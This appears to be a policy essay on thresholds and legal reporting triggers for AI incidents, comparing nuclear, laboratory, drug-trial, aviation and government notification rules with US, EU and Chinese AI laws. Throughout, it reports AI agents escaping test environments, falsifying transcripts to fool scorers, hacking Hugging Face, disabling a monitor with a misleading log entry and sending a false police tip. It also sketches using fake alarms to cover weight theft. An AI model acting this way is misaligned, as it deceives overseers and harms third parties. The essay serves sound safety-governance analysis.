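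The total is less alarming than it sounds, because it includes failed attempts and most of the events were not known to have caused real-world harm. In some tests, the companies were trying to provoke misbehaviour. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape or tamper with its test environment in 1.5 per cent of runs in one set of experiments, but Anthropic had designed the tasks so that the model couldn't complete them without escaping. Companies also carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs, or more, so a low rate of misbehaviour can still produce a large total.

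For roughly 30,000 events, answering each one with a $20 million shutdown would cost the companies $600 billion, and nobody proposes doing that. If they instead ran the events through the detector described above, it would raise about 300 false alarms, and acting on those would cost $6 billion. If one event in 10,000 is dangerous, three of the events would be dangerous, and acting on the alarms would prevent about $27 billion in losses on average. If one in a million is dangerous, acting on the alarms would prevent less than $0.3 billion.

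When there are many events to investigate, each one may have to wait behind others, and that wait adds to the delay. Spending six hours on each of 30,000 events would take 180,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for 100 people. Spending six hours on each of 300 alarms would take one person about a year. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, blamed the slow pace of its disclosures partly on having to make sense of "petabytes of agent activity logs", according to Asianet Newsable.

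The events are also not independent. Halting one test in July would have stopped hundreds of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. If the 30,000 events came from only 50 different weaknesses, a company would need to consider 50 precautions, and each would probably be more valuable than it looks from the figures for a single event.

The total also gives little idea of the base rate, because other counts from the same period differ so much. By 26 September, OpenAI had warned more than 100 organisations about misaligned activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). California's November complaint against OpenAI alleges that the company told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times but had publicly reported only 27 cases, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After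 Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. No court has tested these claims, and they don't mean there were 80 successful attacks. OpenAI says its review so far has found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face break-in.

The one severe case gives a low base rate if it is divided by tens of thousands of events and a high one if it is divided by 27. A company needs to decide what it is counting before it calculates a threshold, or it can choose the count that gives the answer it prefers.

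An anomaly that isn't known to have caused harm may not be harmless. Nobody knew of any harm when OpenAI's on-call staff let the ExploitGym test continue in June, but the company has since conceded in its technical report that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have prompted an earlier response. A company reviewing thousands of anomalies will usually be right to assume that the next one is minor, which makes it easy to miss a serious one.

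### Objections to the arithmetic

Nobody knows the probabilities, but the figure of 0.9 per cent doesn't have to be exact. The engineer only needs to know whether p is above or below 0.2 per cent. If one colleague puts it at 1 per cent and another at 10 per cent, both should still vote to take the model offline.

The objection is stronger when the estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, as 0.009 and 0.9 per cent do. She then can't use the formula to decide whether to take the model offline, but she can still use it for cheaper measures. Suppose that blocking the unknown address costs $2,000 in staff time and disruption, and would prevent only 1 per cent of the loss, or $100 million. The threshold for blocking it is about 0.002 per cent, which even the lower estimate exceeds. She can block the address at once, pause the agents if the evidence gets worse, and take the whole model offline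 only if it gets worse still. Responding in stages is the best way to handle uncertainty about p, because she can act before anyone agrees on the estimate.

A more worrying problem is that a tiny chance of a vast disaster can justify almost anything, so someone who wanted the model switched off could always win the argument by describing a bigger catastrophe. If L were $10 trillion instead of $10 billion, the threshold would fall to about one in 500,000, and the company should act even on alarms that are real only 0.009 per cent of the time.

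Part of the answer is that p and L have to describe the same outcome. Most dangerous events would not lead to the worst imaginable disaster. If one in a thousand of them would cause a $10 trillion loss and the rest would cause none, the average loss from a dangerous event is $10 billion again, and the threshold is back at 0.2 per cent. The same kind of argument can also be made against switching a model off. Switching off a biology model has a tiny chance of delaying the vaccine that would have stopped a pandemic, and by that reasoning, if the pandemic were large enough, the company could never switch the model off.

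These replies limit the problem but don't remove it, because somebody still has to estimate how often a dangerous event becomes a catastrophe. The company can at least do this in advance by writing down the disasters it is guarding against, how a failure could lead to each, and the figures it will use, so that nobody makes up a larger L during an incident.

Many people also object to putting a price on deaths, which governments do routinely when they decide which safety measures to pay for. The US Department of Transportation values each death prevented at a little over $13 million, which makes $10 billion equivalent to roughly 750 deaths. People who find this distasteful can instead ask how many needless nights offline they would accept to prevent one such disaster. A threshold of 0.2 per cent implies about 500, while someone who would accept only ten has a threshold of about 9 per cent.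 Even without an answer, the engineer must either leave the model on or switch it off.

Who bears the losses matters more than their size. The company and its customers bear most of the cost of a false alarm, while strangers might suffer most of the harm from a missed disaster. Suppose a false alarm costs $20 million and the company expects a disaster to cost it only $500 million in fines, compensation and lost sales. It would then act only if the chance that an alarm was real exceeded 20 divided by 520, or nearly 4 per cent, so it would ignore an alarm with a 0.9 per cent chance. The company could calculate correctly and still take too much risk with other people's lives, which is a good reason for somebody outside the company to have a say in the default rule.

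Finally, an adversary could exploit a company that reacts to every alarm. If the model goes offline whenever the monitor crashes, a rival or a hostile government could crash the monitor and cost the company $20 million a night at little expense. A cleverer attacker could use false alarms as cover. If the attacker set off ten fake alarms for every ordinary false one, the chance that any given alarm was real would fall from 0.9 per cent to about 0.08 per cent, which is below the threshold. A company that followed the formula mechanically would then stop responding, and the attacker could steal the weights.

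The company should treat a run of fake alarms as evidence that a real theft is more likely, because somebody who can crash the monitor at will already has some control over the company's systems. It can also make the monitor harder to reach from outside and fix whatever weakness the attacker is using. First steps that cause little disruption help too, because an attacker gains much less from making the company block an address for an hour than from making it take its model offline for the night.

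## Rules in other hazardous fields that require action before an explanation

Nuclear plants, pathogen laboratories, drug companies and airlines have all had incidents in which something was missing or had gone wrong and nobody knew why. Their regulators wrote rules that require action based on something people can check early, before there is a full explanation. Most of these rules require people to notify someone, but very few require them to stop what they are doing.

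### Missing uranium

A plant that processes highly enriched uranium always finds slightly less of it than its records show, because some sticks to the insides of pipes, some leaves with the waste, and every measurement is slightly off. The cause of a shortfall is probably one of these, but it could also be a thief collecting material for a bomb.

The plant's accountants take the stock at the last count, add what has arrived, subtract what has left, and compare the result with a new count. They call the gap between the two the inventory difference. The figures below are invented and are for uranium-235, the form of uranium that matters for weapons.

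| | Uranium-235 |
|---|---|
| Stock at the last count | 100.00 kg |
| Received since then | 60.00 kg |
| Shipped or discarded since then | 55.00 kg |
| Stock according to the books | 105.00 kg |
| Stock according to the new count | 104.55 kg |
| Inventory difference | 0.45 kg |

The plant then has to decide whether 450 grams is a lot. eCFR's *Formula Quantities of Strategic Special Nuclear Material*, part of the US government's online regulations, contains the rules for the most dangerous material. A plant must count its stock at least every six months. Within 45 days of starting a count, it must calculate the difference and its standard error, which is roughly how much the figure tends to vary from measurement error alone. It must investigate and report any difference that exceeds both three times the standard error and 300 grams (200 grams for plutonium).

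If the standard error is 120 grams, the limit is three times that, or 360 grams, and the missing 450 grams triggers an investigation. If the standard error is 200 grams, the limit is 600 grams and no investigation is triggered. A higher limit could tempt an operator to measure badly, so the regulations also cap the standard error at 0.1 per cent of roughly all the material that went into the calculation, which would be about 320 grams here.

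False alarms should be rare. If measurement errors follow the usual bell curve, a plant that has lost nothing will show an apparent loss of more than three standard errors about once in 740 counts, or once in 370 years at two counts a year. But small thefts can go undetected. With a standard error of 120 grams, someone who took 200 grams between counts would trigger the test only about 9 per cent of the time. After five counts they would have a kilogram, and a 62 per cent chance of never having triggered it. Adding the five differences would probably expose them, because the total would average 1,000 grams with a standard error of only about 270. The regulations require plants to look for such trends in the results from each stage of processing.

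Because six months is too long to wait if somebody takes a lot at once, a plant's monitoring of the material easiest to use in a weapon must have at least a 95 per cent chance of detecting the sudden loss of 5 kilograms of uranium-235 or 2 kilograms of plutonium within three working days. If an alarm goes off and the estimated loss is larger than that, the plant must phone the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) within 24 hours and suspend the processing connected with the alarm until it has finished its planned checks. A continuous process may run for another 24 hours while staff look for mistakes in the records. The plant also need not stop if stopping would make the alarm harder to resolve. An AI company might want the same exception, since switching off a computer can erase memory that investigators need.

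The plant can close an alarm by finding a clerical or calculation error that clearly caused it, by identifying some other "assignable cause", or by establishing that no material is missing. If it misses the time limit in its approved plan, it has to phone the NRC. "Assignable cause" is a fairly loose term. For instance, someone could cite a crashed update to close the alarm on both the dark monitor and the transfer. The regulations reduce this danger by keeping the accounting staff independent of production and requiring checks that could catch records falsified by any one employee, or by certain pairs of employees working together. An AI company could copy the independence rule with little effort by not letting a team whose test would be interrupted decide that the alarm is explained.

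A plant that discovers a theft, an attempted theft or an actual loss has one hour to phone the NRC, but eCFR's *Reports of loss or theft or attempted theft or unauthorized production* exempts inventory differences from that deadline. A separate security rule in the eCFR sets the same one-hour limit when there is "reason to believe" that a person has stolen or diverted the material, or tried to. An unexplained number isn't normally enough for that. The plant needs something that points to a person, such as a broken seal. Until then it doesn't have to suspect anybody, but it can't drop the matter either. (The NRC proposed new security rules in June 2026, so the wording may change.)

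The limits also depend on how dangerous the material is. Low-enriched uranium has to be enriched further before it can be used in a bomb. In the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), its fixed limit was 9,000 grams of uranium-235, thirty times higher, and plants had 60 days to do the calculation.

### Lost vials

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification of theft, loss, or release* covers American laboratories that keep anthrax, Ebola virus, ricin and other listed "select agents". Anyone who discovers a theft or loss must immediately tell the federal health or agriculture authorities, and the police or FBI as appropriate. The first notice, which can be a phone call, covers what is missing, roughly how much, when and where it went missing, and which law enforcement agencies know. The full form is due within seven days, and the laboratory can update its first notice in the meantime, as the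 Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ* explains.

A loss is a failure to account for something. As with the health-privacy presumption, the laboratory doesn't have to decide who is to blame. It must report even if it later finds a missing vial or learns who took it. This removes the temptation to search for a few days first and then say nothing.

Nearly all of these reports turn out to have ordinary explanations. In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program, which runs the system, received nine reports of losses and none of thefts, and it referred all nine to the FBI. Eight were record-keeping problems, such as a vial that somebody used up without updating the list, and in the ninth case the laboratory recovered the missing material. There were also eight losses in 2018, and the FBI found no link to a crime in any of them, according to an official report quoted by Judicial Watch.

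That makes 17 losses in those two years without a known theft. The next one will probably be clerical too, but 17 is a small number. If one loss in ten were a theft, there would still be about a 17 per cent chance of seeing none in 17. The 230 registered organisations produce nine losses a year, few enough for the FBI to look at every one.

The same rule covers releases, such as a needle-stick injury or a spill outside the safety cabinet. Laboratories reported 273 releases in 2024 and gave 945 people medical monitoring or treatment. Nobody fell ill. Some of those people may have taken antibiotics they didn't need, but anthrax is much harder to treat once symptoms appear.

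The reporting rule doesn't require a laboratory to stop work. That decision falls under a written plan, which eCFR's *Incident response* requires each laboratory to have. The plan must cover inventory discrepancies as well as thefts.

The main gap in the system is that germs grow, so a thief can take a drop from a vial, put the vial back and grow more at home without changing the count. The FBI concluded that the anthrax mailed to American senators and newsrooms in 2001, which killed five people, came from a flask in an army laboratory, though the flask itself was never missing.

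### Suspected reactions in drug trials

People in drug trials are often ill already, and some of them will die whatever they take. A company can't treat every death as the drug's fault, but it can't wait for proof either. eCFR's *IND safety reporting*, the US rule for trials of new drugs, therefore grades events by how sure the company is that the drug caused them. An "adverse event" is anything bad that happens to a person taking the drug, whatever the cause. It becomes a "suspected adverse reaction" when there is a "reasonable possibility" that the drug caused it, which the rule defines as evidence to suggest a causal relationship. It is an "adverse reaction" only if the drug did cause it.

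The company must report a problem once it suspects that the drug caused it, and the regulation gives examples of evidence that supports this suspicion. A single case of severe liver injury can be enough, because doctors know that drugs often cause it. One or more ruptured tendons can also be enough, if such ruptures are rare among the people in the trial. For common problems, such as heart attacks among heart patients, the company has to show that they happen more often in people who get the drug than in people who don't.

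If a suspected reaction to a drug is serious and unexpected, the company must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and every doctor running a trial of the drug within 15 days of determining that the case qualifies for reporting. If the reaction is fatal or life-threatening, the company must tell the FDA within seven days of first learning of it. Suppose the company learns on 1 March that a patient has died of liver failure. It must tell the FDA by 8 March. If the patient instead spends a week in hospital, never in immediate danger, and the company takes until 10 March to determine that the case qualifies, the deadline is 25 March. Taking longer to assess a case therefore delays the deadline only if the reaction is not fatal or life-threatening.

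The report doesn't stop the trial. If the company later finds an innocent explanation, it sends a follow-up report, but the explanation doesn't cancel its duty to report. The regulation also lets the company deny that a report is an admission that the drug did harm. AI companies worried about lawsuits would probably want the same protection, and regulators would give up very little by offering it.

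Companies have tended to report too much, and a doctor who receives hundreds of reports may miss the one that matters. In December 2025 the FDA announced final guidance on these reports (FDA, 2025). *Sponsor responsibilities* (RQA, 2025), a summary by a professional association, describes one aim as reducing reports of events that don't reflect a real change in risk.

The definition of "unexpected" used in drug trials could be useful for AI. Before a trial, the company writes a brochure for doctors listing the drug's known harms and their severity. If the brochure mentions only raised liver enzymes, then the death of liver tissue is unexpected, even though both are liver problems. AI developers already publish documents describing how their models misbehave in tests, and they could count misbehavior as unexpected if it is missing from those documents or more severe than what they describe.

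A similar provision covers harms that a trial is designed to measure. A trial counting deaths doesn't ordinarily report each death separately, but it must still report a death from a severe allergic reaction if the evidence suggests the drug caused it. OpenAI's ExploitGym tested hacking, so attacks on the target software were expected. A rule like this would have separated the unexpected behavior, an improvised message board and forbidden internet access, from the rest of the test in June.

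But an AI version of the drug rule would not help the engineer when she most needs it. A company may report an event as a suspected reaction only if it has evidence suggesting that the drug caused it. The engineer has no evidence yet that the model caused anything, so she would have nothing to report.

### The grounding of the 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX 8 flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea about 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another 737 MAX 8, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 on board.

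China grounded all 96 of its Boeing 737 MAX 8s the day after the Ethiopian Airlines crash, according to Fortune's *Boeing Under Pressure as China Grounds the 737 MAX 8* (2019). Its regulator didn't claim to know the cause, but saw "some degree of similarity" between the two accidents because both aircraft were new and had crashed during take-off, according to DW's *China orders grounding of all Boeing 737 MAX 8 planes* (2019). Ethiopian Airlines grounded its own 737 MAX 8 fleet while stating that "we don't know the cause of the accident", according to International Airport Review's *Chinese Civil Aviation Authority suspends use of Boeing 737 MAX 8*.

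The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), told other regulators on the day of China's order that it had received no data that would allow it "to draw any conclusions or take any actions" (*Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community*, 2019). On 12 March its acting head, Daniel Elwell, still saw "no basis to order grounding the aircraft", according to Insurance Journal (2019). More than 40 other countries had acted by then. The FAA reversed itself and grounded the aircraft on 13 March, hours after Canada did, as WHYY's *U.S., Canada ground Boeing 737 Max 8s after Ethiopia crash* reports.

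By then, investigators had found wreckage that showed how the Ethiopian aircraft was configured just after take-off, and analysts had refined the satellite data on its flight path. The FAA's order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), cites only the "possibility of a shared cause". So the FAA also acted before it had an explanation, but it wanted physical evidence connecting the crashes first, whereas China acted on their circumstances alone.

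Two similar crashes of a new aircraft within five months gave China good evidence that something was wrong with the MAX, even without any wreckage to examine. Suppose, in round numbers, that the MAX had made 500,000 flights by then, and that a sound modern jet crashes fatally once in five million flights. The chance of two or more crashes through bad luck alone would be about one in 200. That figure overstates the case a bit, because regulators watch many types of aircraft and one of them will eventually have bad luck.

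The FAA's point was fair in general, because a regulator that grounds aircraft over every coincidence will ground a lot of safe ones, but in this case it already knew of a possible cause. Its notice of 11 March listed changes to flight-control software called MCAS, which it expected to make compulsory by April. Investigators later found that in both crashes a faulty sensor reading had made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly.

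The FAA's two extra days caused no deaths. But neither country grounded the aircraft in the 132 days between the crashes, and the second crash killed 157 people. A rule that relies on similarities between disasters can't apply until two have happened, so it is a poor model for an AI rule about mass casualties unless companies and regulators also look for similarities among near misses.

The order had no end date and would last until the FAA decided that the emergency no longer required it. Anybody with a substantial interest had 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review it. Airlines could still get permission to fly empty aircraft to storage or for repairs and tests. The FAA lifted the order on 18 November 2020, just over 20 months after issuing it, according to the FAA's *737 MAX Timeline* (2020). Investigators had understood the crashes long before then, but that wasn't enough to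 end the grounding. The FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020) required corrective work on each existing aircraft before it flew again, and new training for pilots. Chinese airlines didn't carry passengers on the MAX again until January 2023.

The precaution was very long and expensive, but it was practical. Just 59 operators flew the 387 aircraft, so regulators knew where they all were, and airlines had other aircraft to fly.

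### Notice between governments

In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or other "unexplained incident" involving a possible nuclear detonation that could create a risk of nuclear war. Neither side has to establish the cause before notifying the other. The country whose weapon is involved must also try to make it harmless or destroy it. The agreement also covers unidentified objects detected by missile-warning systems and signs of interference with those systems.

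The agreement has no inspectors or penalties, and each government judges for itself whether an incident could lead to war. It is workable because both sides would suffer if either misread an explosion, and because a direct line between Washington and Moscow already existed.

On 3 October 1986, an explosion in a missile tube crippled K-219, a Soviet submarine carrying nuclear missiles near Bermuda. Moscow told Washington within about a day and assured it that there was no danger of a nuclear explosion. The agreement's negotiators had this sort of accident in mind. Moscow gave notice long before there was any settled explanation. Some Soviet officers blamed a collision with an American submarine, which the US Navy denied.

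The International Health Regulations, in force since 2007, bind nearly every country. If a government has evidence of an unexpected or unusual public health event that may become an international emergency, it must give the World Health Organization (WHO) all the relevant information, "irrespective of origin or source". The duty covers deliberate poisonings, laboratory accidents and viruses from bats.

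Governments must notify the WHO of an event that meets at least two of four criteria: its impact is serious, it is unusual or unexpected, there is a significant risk that it will spread across borders, or there is a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade. They must always report a few diseases, including smallpox. A government has 48 hours to assess an urgent report and then 24 hours to notify the WHO. After notifying the WHO, the government has to keep it informed. Notification doesn't commit anyone to declaring an emergency.

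In April 2009, American laboratories found an unfamiliar flu virus in two children in southern California. The virus resembled pig flu, but neither child had been near pigs, and the children had no known connection with each other. The laboratories confirmed the second case on 17 April, and the United States notified the WHO the next day. The warning didn't prevent a pandemic, but it gave other countries an early start on testing and vaccines.

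China did much worse ten years later. The WHO learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019 from a notice on the city health commission's website, not from a notification by the national government. It asked for details on 1 January, and Chinese officials answered on 3 January, although the regulations allow only 24 hours for an initial reply. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus by about then, but scientists elsewhere had no sequence until 11 January. Scientists and governments still disagree about where the virus came from, so a duty to report that began only once the origin was known would still not apply.

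A government has reason to stay quiet about an outbreak because other countries may close their borders to its people and goods. An AI company has a similar reason to stay quiet about a failure that could drive customers away. The health regulations partly address this by letting the WHO use information from other sources and ask the government to confirm it. An AI authority that accepted reports from cloud companies and from victims such as Hugging Face wouldn't have to depend on the developer to come forward.

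### What an AI rule could borrow

Only two of these rules require operations to stop, and both need more than an unexplained anomaly. One requires a large estimated loss of weapons material, and the other followed 346 deaths. The rules as a whole are good precedents for calling an authority on the first night, but weaker ones for shutting down a model because a monitor has stopped working.

They also depend on conditions that AI companies only partly share.

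| Other fields | Frontier AI |
|---|---|
| The dangerous thing is countable: grams, vials, aircraft | Copying the weights leaves the original in place, so nothing goes missing |
| Nuclear plants measure their own errors | Few companies know how often a monitor crashes or an unregistered transfer turns out to be a backup |
| There are few operators, and regulators know them | There are few frontier developers, but a great many customers and no list of stolen copies |
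| Regulators have decades of reports to compare | Most of the serious incidents with agents date from 2026 |
| Outsiders can often find evidence for themselves, in wreckage or in patients | The developer holds most of the evidence |

A company can get round the first of these by counting what leaves instead of what remains. Suppose the weights fill one terabyte and the company's whole network sends out 1,000 terabytes a day. If the part nobody can account for typically varies by 2 terabytes, the nuclear test would set a limit of 6, and a stolen copy would never show up. But the machines that store the weights send much less. If their unexplained traffic varies by only 0.05 terabytes, the limit is 0.15, and a full copy is nearly seven times over it. A patient thief could spread the copy over 20 days and stay under the limit each day, but the total would then be about 4.5 standard errors above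 normal. (This assumes that the daily errors are independent, and that whoever is stealing the weights can't alter the count.)

Counting bytes doesn't help with harms that require moving very little data. The Mythos 5 agent that tried to infect a stranger's software project didn't need to move much, and neither would a customer who wanted a recipe for a pathogen. For these cases, the drug rule is a better model than the nuclear one because it uses a written list of expected behaviour to identify anything worse.

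An AI rule has to base its deadlines on how quickly an agent or a thief could do more damage, which for some failures will be minutes. It shouldn't copy the deadlines from these other fields. Forty-five days makes sense for weighing uranium, and seven days for a death in a clinical trial that doctors are already monitoring.

A defective aircraft also doesn't react to an investigation. Investigators can leave the wreckage in a hangar for a month, and the sensor data will be unchanged when they return. The rules for nuclear material accounting are a better guide because they are designed to catch people who falsify records. But their checks assume only one or two dishonest employees, and far more AI agents than that falsified their transcripts in July.

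Every copy of an AI model has the same weights, so a flaw in one is likely to be in all of them, much as it was with the Boeing 737 MAX. But withdrawing a model can be easier than grounding an aircraft. A developer can shut down the copies on its own servers within minutes, without having to contact 59 operators or wait for planes in flight to land.

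## When the duty to report begins

The engineer could phone an authority on the first night, much as a nuclear plant or a pathogen laboratory would have to. Whether the law requires her company to do so depends on the *reporting trigger*, the fact or degree of belief that starts the legal deadline for notifying an authority. If the trigger is met only after people have died, a three-day deadline is of little use.

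### Four triggers and one theft

A law can make the duty to report begin at confirmed harm, when the company knows that somebody is hurt or something is damaged, or at a confirmed cause, when the company knows what went wrong. The duty can also begin at reasonable belief, when the company has facts that would persuade a sensible person that a reportable event has happened, even without proof. Or it can begin at suspicion, when the company finds something that could be a reportable event but probably isn't.

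On the first night, the engineer's company would have to report only if the duty begins at suspicion. Nobody is known to be ill, the cause has not been established, and a 15 per cent chance of theft would probably be too low to support a reasonable belief that theft had occurred.

To see how far apart the triggers are, suppose the transfer was a theft. On day 3 the storage provider replies that it never received a backup. On day 20 investigators trace the transfer to a stolen password. On day 150 doctors establish that somebody used the stolen model to make the pathogen behind an outbreak.

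| Trigger | What starts the clock | Report due, with 15 days allowed | Report due, with 72 hours allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mere suspicion | The unexplained transfer, day 1 | Day 16 | Day 4 |
| Reasonable belief | The provider's answer, day 3 | Day 18 | Day 6 |
| Confirmed cause | The stolen password, day 20 | Day 35 | Day 23 |
| Confirmed harm | The doctors' finding, day 150 | Day 165 | Day 153 |

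Shortening the deadline from 15 days to 72 hours brings the report forward by 12 days, while moving the trigger from confirmed harm to reasonable belief brings it forward by 147 days. If the provider had instead confirmed the backup on day 3, only the suspicion trigger would have required a report, and the authority wouldn't have needed it.

Confirming the cause is the worst trigger for the duty to report an unexplained failure. If the cause could never be confirmed, for example because a thief left no trace, the duty would never begin. A company that would rather not report would also have a reason not to look very hard for the cause.

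A trigger also has to specify what the company must know or believe. Under a law that requires only a reasonable belief, the duty to report can still begin very late if the company must believe that somebody is already hurt. Three American states have written laws of roughly this kind.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA, gives a developer 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law defines four kinds of incident, and only one of them, a model deceiving its developer, can qualify before anyone is hurt.

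The law also requires a developer to tell the police or another suitable agency within 24 hours about a critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A theft doesn't count as a critical safety incident until it has hurt somebody. Read literally, the law therefore wouldn't require a developer to report a stolen biology model under the 24-hour rule before the first injury, even if the risk was already imminent.

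New York nearly adopted California's trigger. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed the same 15-day deadline and a duty that began only when an incident had definitely taken place, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Legislators got a stricter version, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, gives a developer 72 hours to report after it determines that a critical safety incident has occurred or learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

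The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has the same 72-hour deadline and reasonable-belief wording. It takes effect on the same day as New York's law, but large developers' duties to publish a safety framework and hire independent auditors begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

Both states kept California's four categories almost word for word. So if a model's weights are stolen, the company does not have to report the theft until it reasonably believes that the theft has hurt someone. The lower standard of belief does little to make the company report sooner.

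If an AI agent was responsible, the duty to report could begin earlier in New York and Illinois than in California. Suppose that on day 2 the engineer finds that an agent's account stopped the monitor and then wrote the log entry blaming a software update. These facts suggest that the agent deceived the company, but she can't yet prove it. In New York and Illinois, the company would probably have until day 5 to report, provided the facts also suggested a materially increased catastrophic risk. In California, the company could argue that it hadn't yet discovered any deception.

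Neither New York nor Illinois defines "reasonable belief", so companies and courts will have to work out how much evidence is enough. The penalties are modest. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one from companies with annual revenue above $500 million. A first missed report would therefore cost even the smallest of these companies at most about 0.2 per cent of its annual revenue.

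### The European deadlines

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk, to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Act doesn't specify a number of days for these models, but a code of practice does for the companies that sign it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, and Meta refused.

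The text of the code on artificialintelligenceact.eu sets a deadline for each kind of harm:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the exfiltration of model weights
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of fundamental-rights law.

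These deadlines apply if the model's involvement directly or indirectly led to the harm, or if the company comes to "suspect with reasonable likelihood" that it did. For a death or a power cut, the harm must have occurred, but the company doesn't have to be sure that its model contributed.

Stolen weights are different because the code treats the breach itself as the harm. It refers to "(self-)exfiltration", so the company doesn't have to decide before reporting whether a thief took the model or the model copied itself out. Of the AI rules now in force, this one comes closest to what the engineer needs.

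The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. This is awkward for her because on the first night she doesn't know whether the weights left at all. A cautious company would count from day 1 and report by day 6, while one that waited for the provider's answer would report by day 8. The code doesn't settle which is right, but the two deadlines are only two days apart, rather than five months.

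| Rule | First report due in the invented theft |
|---|---|
| California | Day 151 to the police or a similar agency, because the outbreak is an imminent danger; day 165 to the state's emergency office |
| New York and Illinois, from 2027 | About day 151 to the police or a similar agency; about day 153 to the state |
| EU code of practice | Day 6 to day 8 |

The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and access to models, and fine companies up to 3 per cent of their global turnover, according to the technology news site The Next Web. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, the maximum fine would be $300 million, a hundred times New York's maximum for a repeat violation.

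### China's rules and the channel with Washington

China's Administrative Measures for the Reporting of National Cybersecurity Incidents took effect on 1 November 2025. They apply to network operators generally, not specifically to AI, and set much shorter deadlines than the Western rules. An operator of critical infrastructure has one hour to report an incident above a set level of severity, and most other operators have four hours.

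The definition of an incident covers attacks, human error, hidden vulnerabilities, hardware and software faults, and natural disasters. An operator that can't establish the cause in time may report the basic facts first and add the rest later. It must submit a full report within 30 days of dealing with the incident.

Under the measures, an incident must still cause damage before it has to be reported. It reaches the reporting level if, for example, it exposes the personal data of more than a million people or causes direct losses of more than 5 million yuan, about $700,000. A monitoring outage alone wouldn't qualify, and a copied model might, depending on how officials valued the loss. An older Chinese rule, from August 2023, is specific to generative AI. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) describes it as requiring companies to report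 "illegal content" and to give users a way to report problems. It has little bearing on an agent that breaks into a server.

Governments may also need to warn each other. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The nuclear agreement of 1971 explicitly covered "unexplained" incidents, but the announcement alone doesn't establish whether the AI channel would cover an unexplained transfer as well as a confirmed attack. If a company in California has no duty to report a stolen model until somebody is hurt, the US government may not know about the theft and so be unable to warn China.

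### How the rules handled the incidents of 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face was the first serious test of these laws, and in California the duty to report never began. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that state officials decided the break-in fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed his earlier, broader bill instead of vetoing it.

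The officials' decision follows easily from the text for three of the four categories, since nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. The deception category is less clear. OpenAI's agents falsified some of their transcripts to fool an automated scorer during an evaluation designed to test hacking, not deception. Somebody could fairly argue that this was deception outside a test meant to provoke it, but they would still have to show that it demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk, which is a matter of judgement.

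In Europe, OpenAI notified the AI Office, which found the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). Fischer and Presta think it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the break-in. The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one that causes death or injury, disrupts infrastructure, breaches fundamental rights, or seriously harms property or the environment, and the break-in arguably did none of these. The Commission's guidance adds cybersecurity breaches to the definition, but it isn't binding.

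The duty to report may also exclude unreleased models. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that Article 55 applies once a model is on the market, and OpenAI has said that the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was an internal one it never released. That wouldn't fully excuse OpenAI, because GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale and took part too. But it would excuse a developer whose unreleased model acted alone, and unreleased models are often a company's most capable.

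If the code's five-day deadline applied, it ran from 20 July, when OpenAI learned that its agents were involved, to 25 July. The message board in May and June and the outage on 4 July didn't trigger a deadline, because OpenAI didn't yet connect them with a breach of anybody's systems. If suspicion were enough to trigger the duty, a deadline could have started on 27 June, when responders traced forbidden activity to a particular test. It is uncertain whether an official reading the resulting report would have seen more in it than OpenAI's own staff did.

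No trigger helps with an incident that the company hasn't noticed. In the German case, outside researchers discovered before OpenAI or the AI Office did that OpenAI's agents had taken over a wiki. A trigger would also have made little difference to the false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, writes that the model sent the tip in July, Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police heard in early October. A 72-hour rule could have shortened only the second, shorter delay.

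The Medicare breach in Australia is a better argument for a legal deadline. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI emailed the government a month after discovering the breach. The company had, in effect, chosen to wait until it had confirmed the cause. It later apologised and conceded that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner, without waiting to complete its internal investigation.

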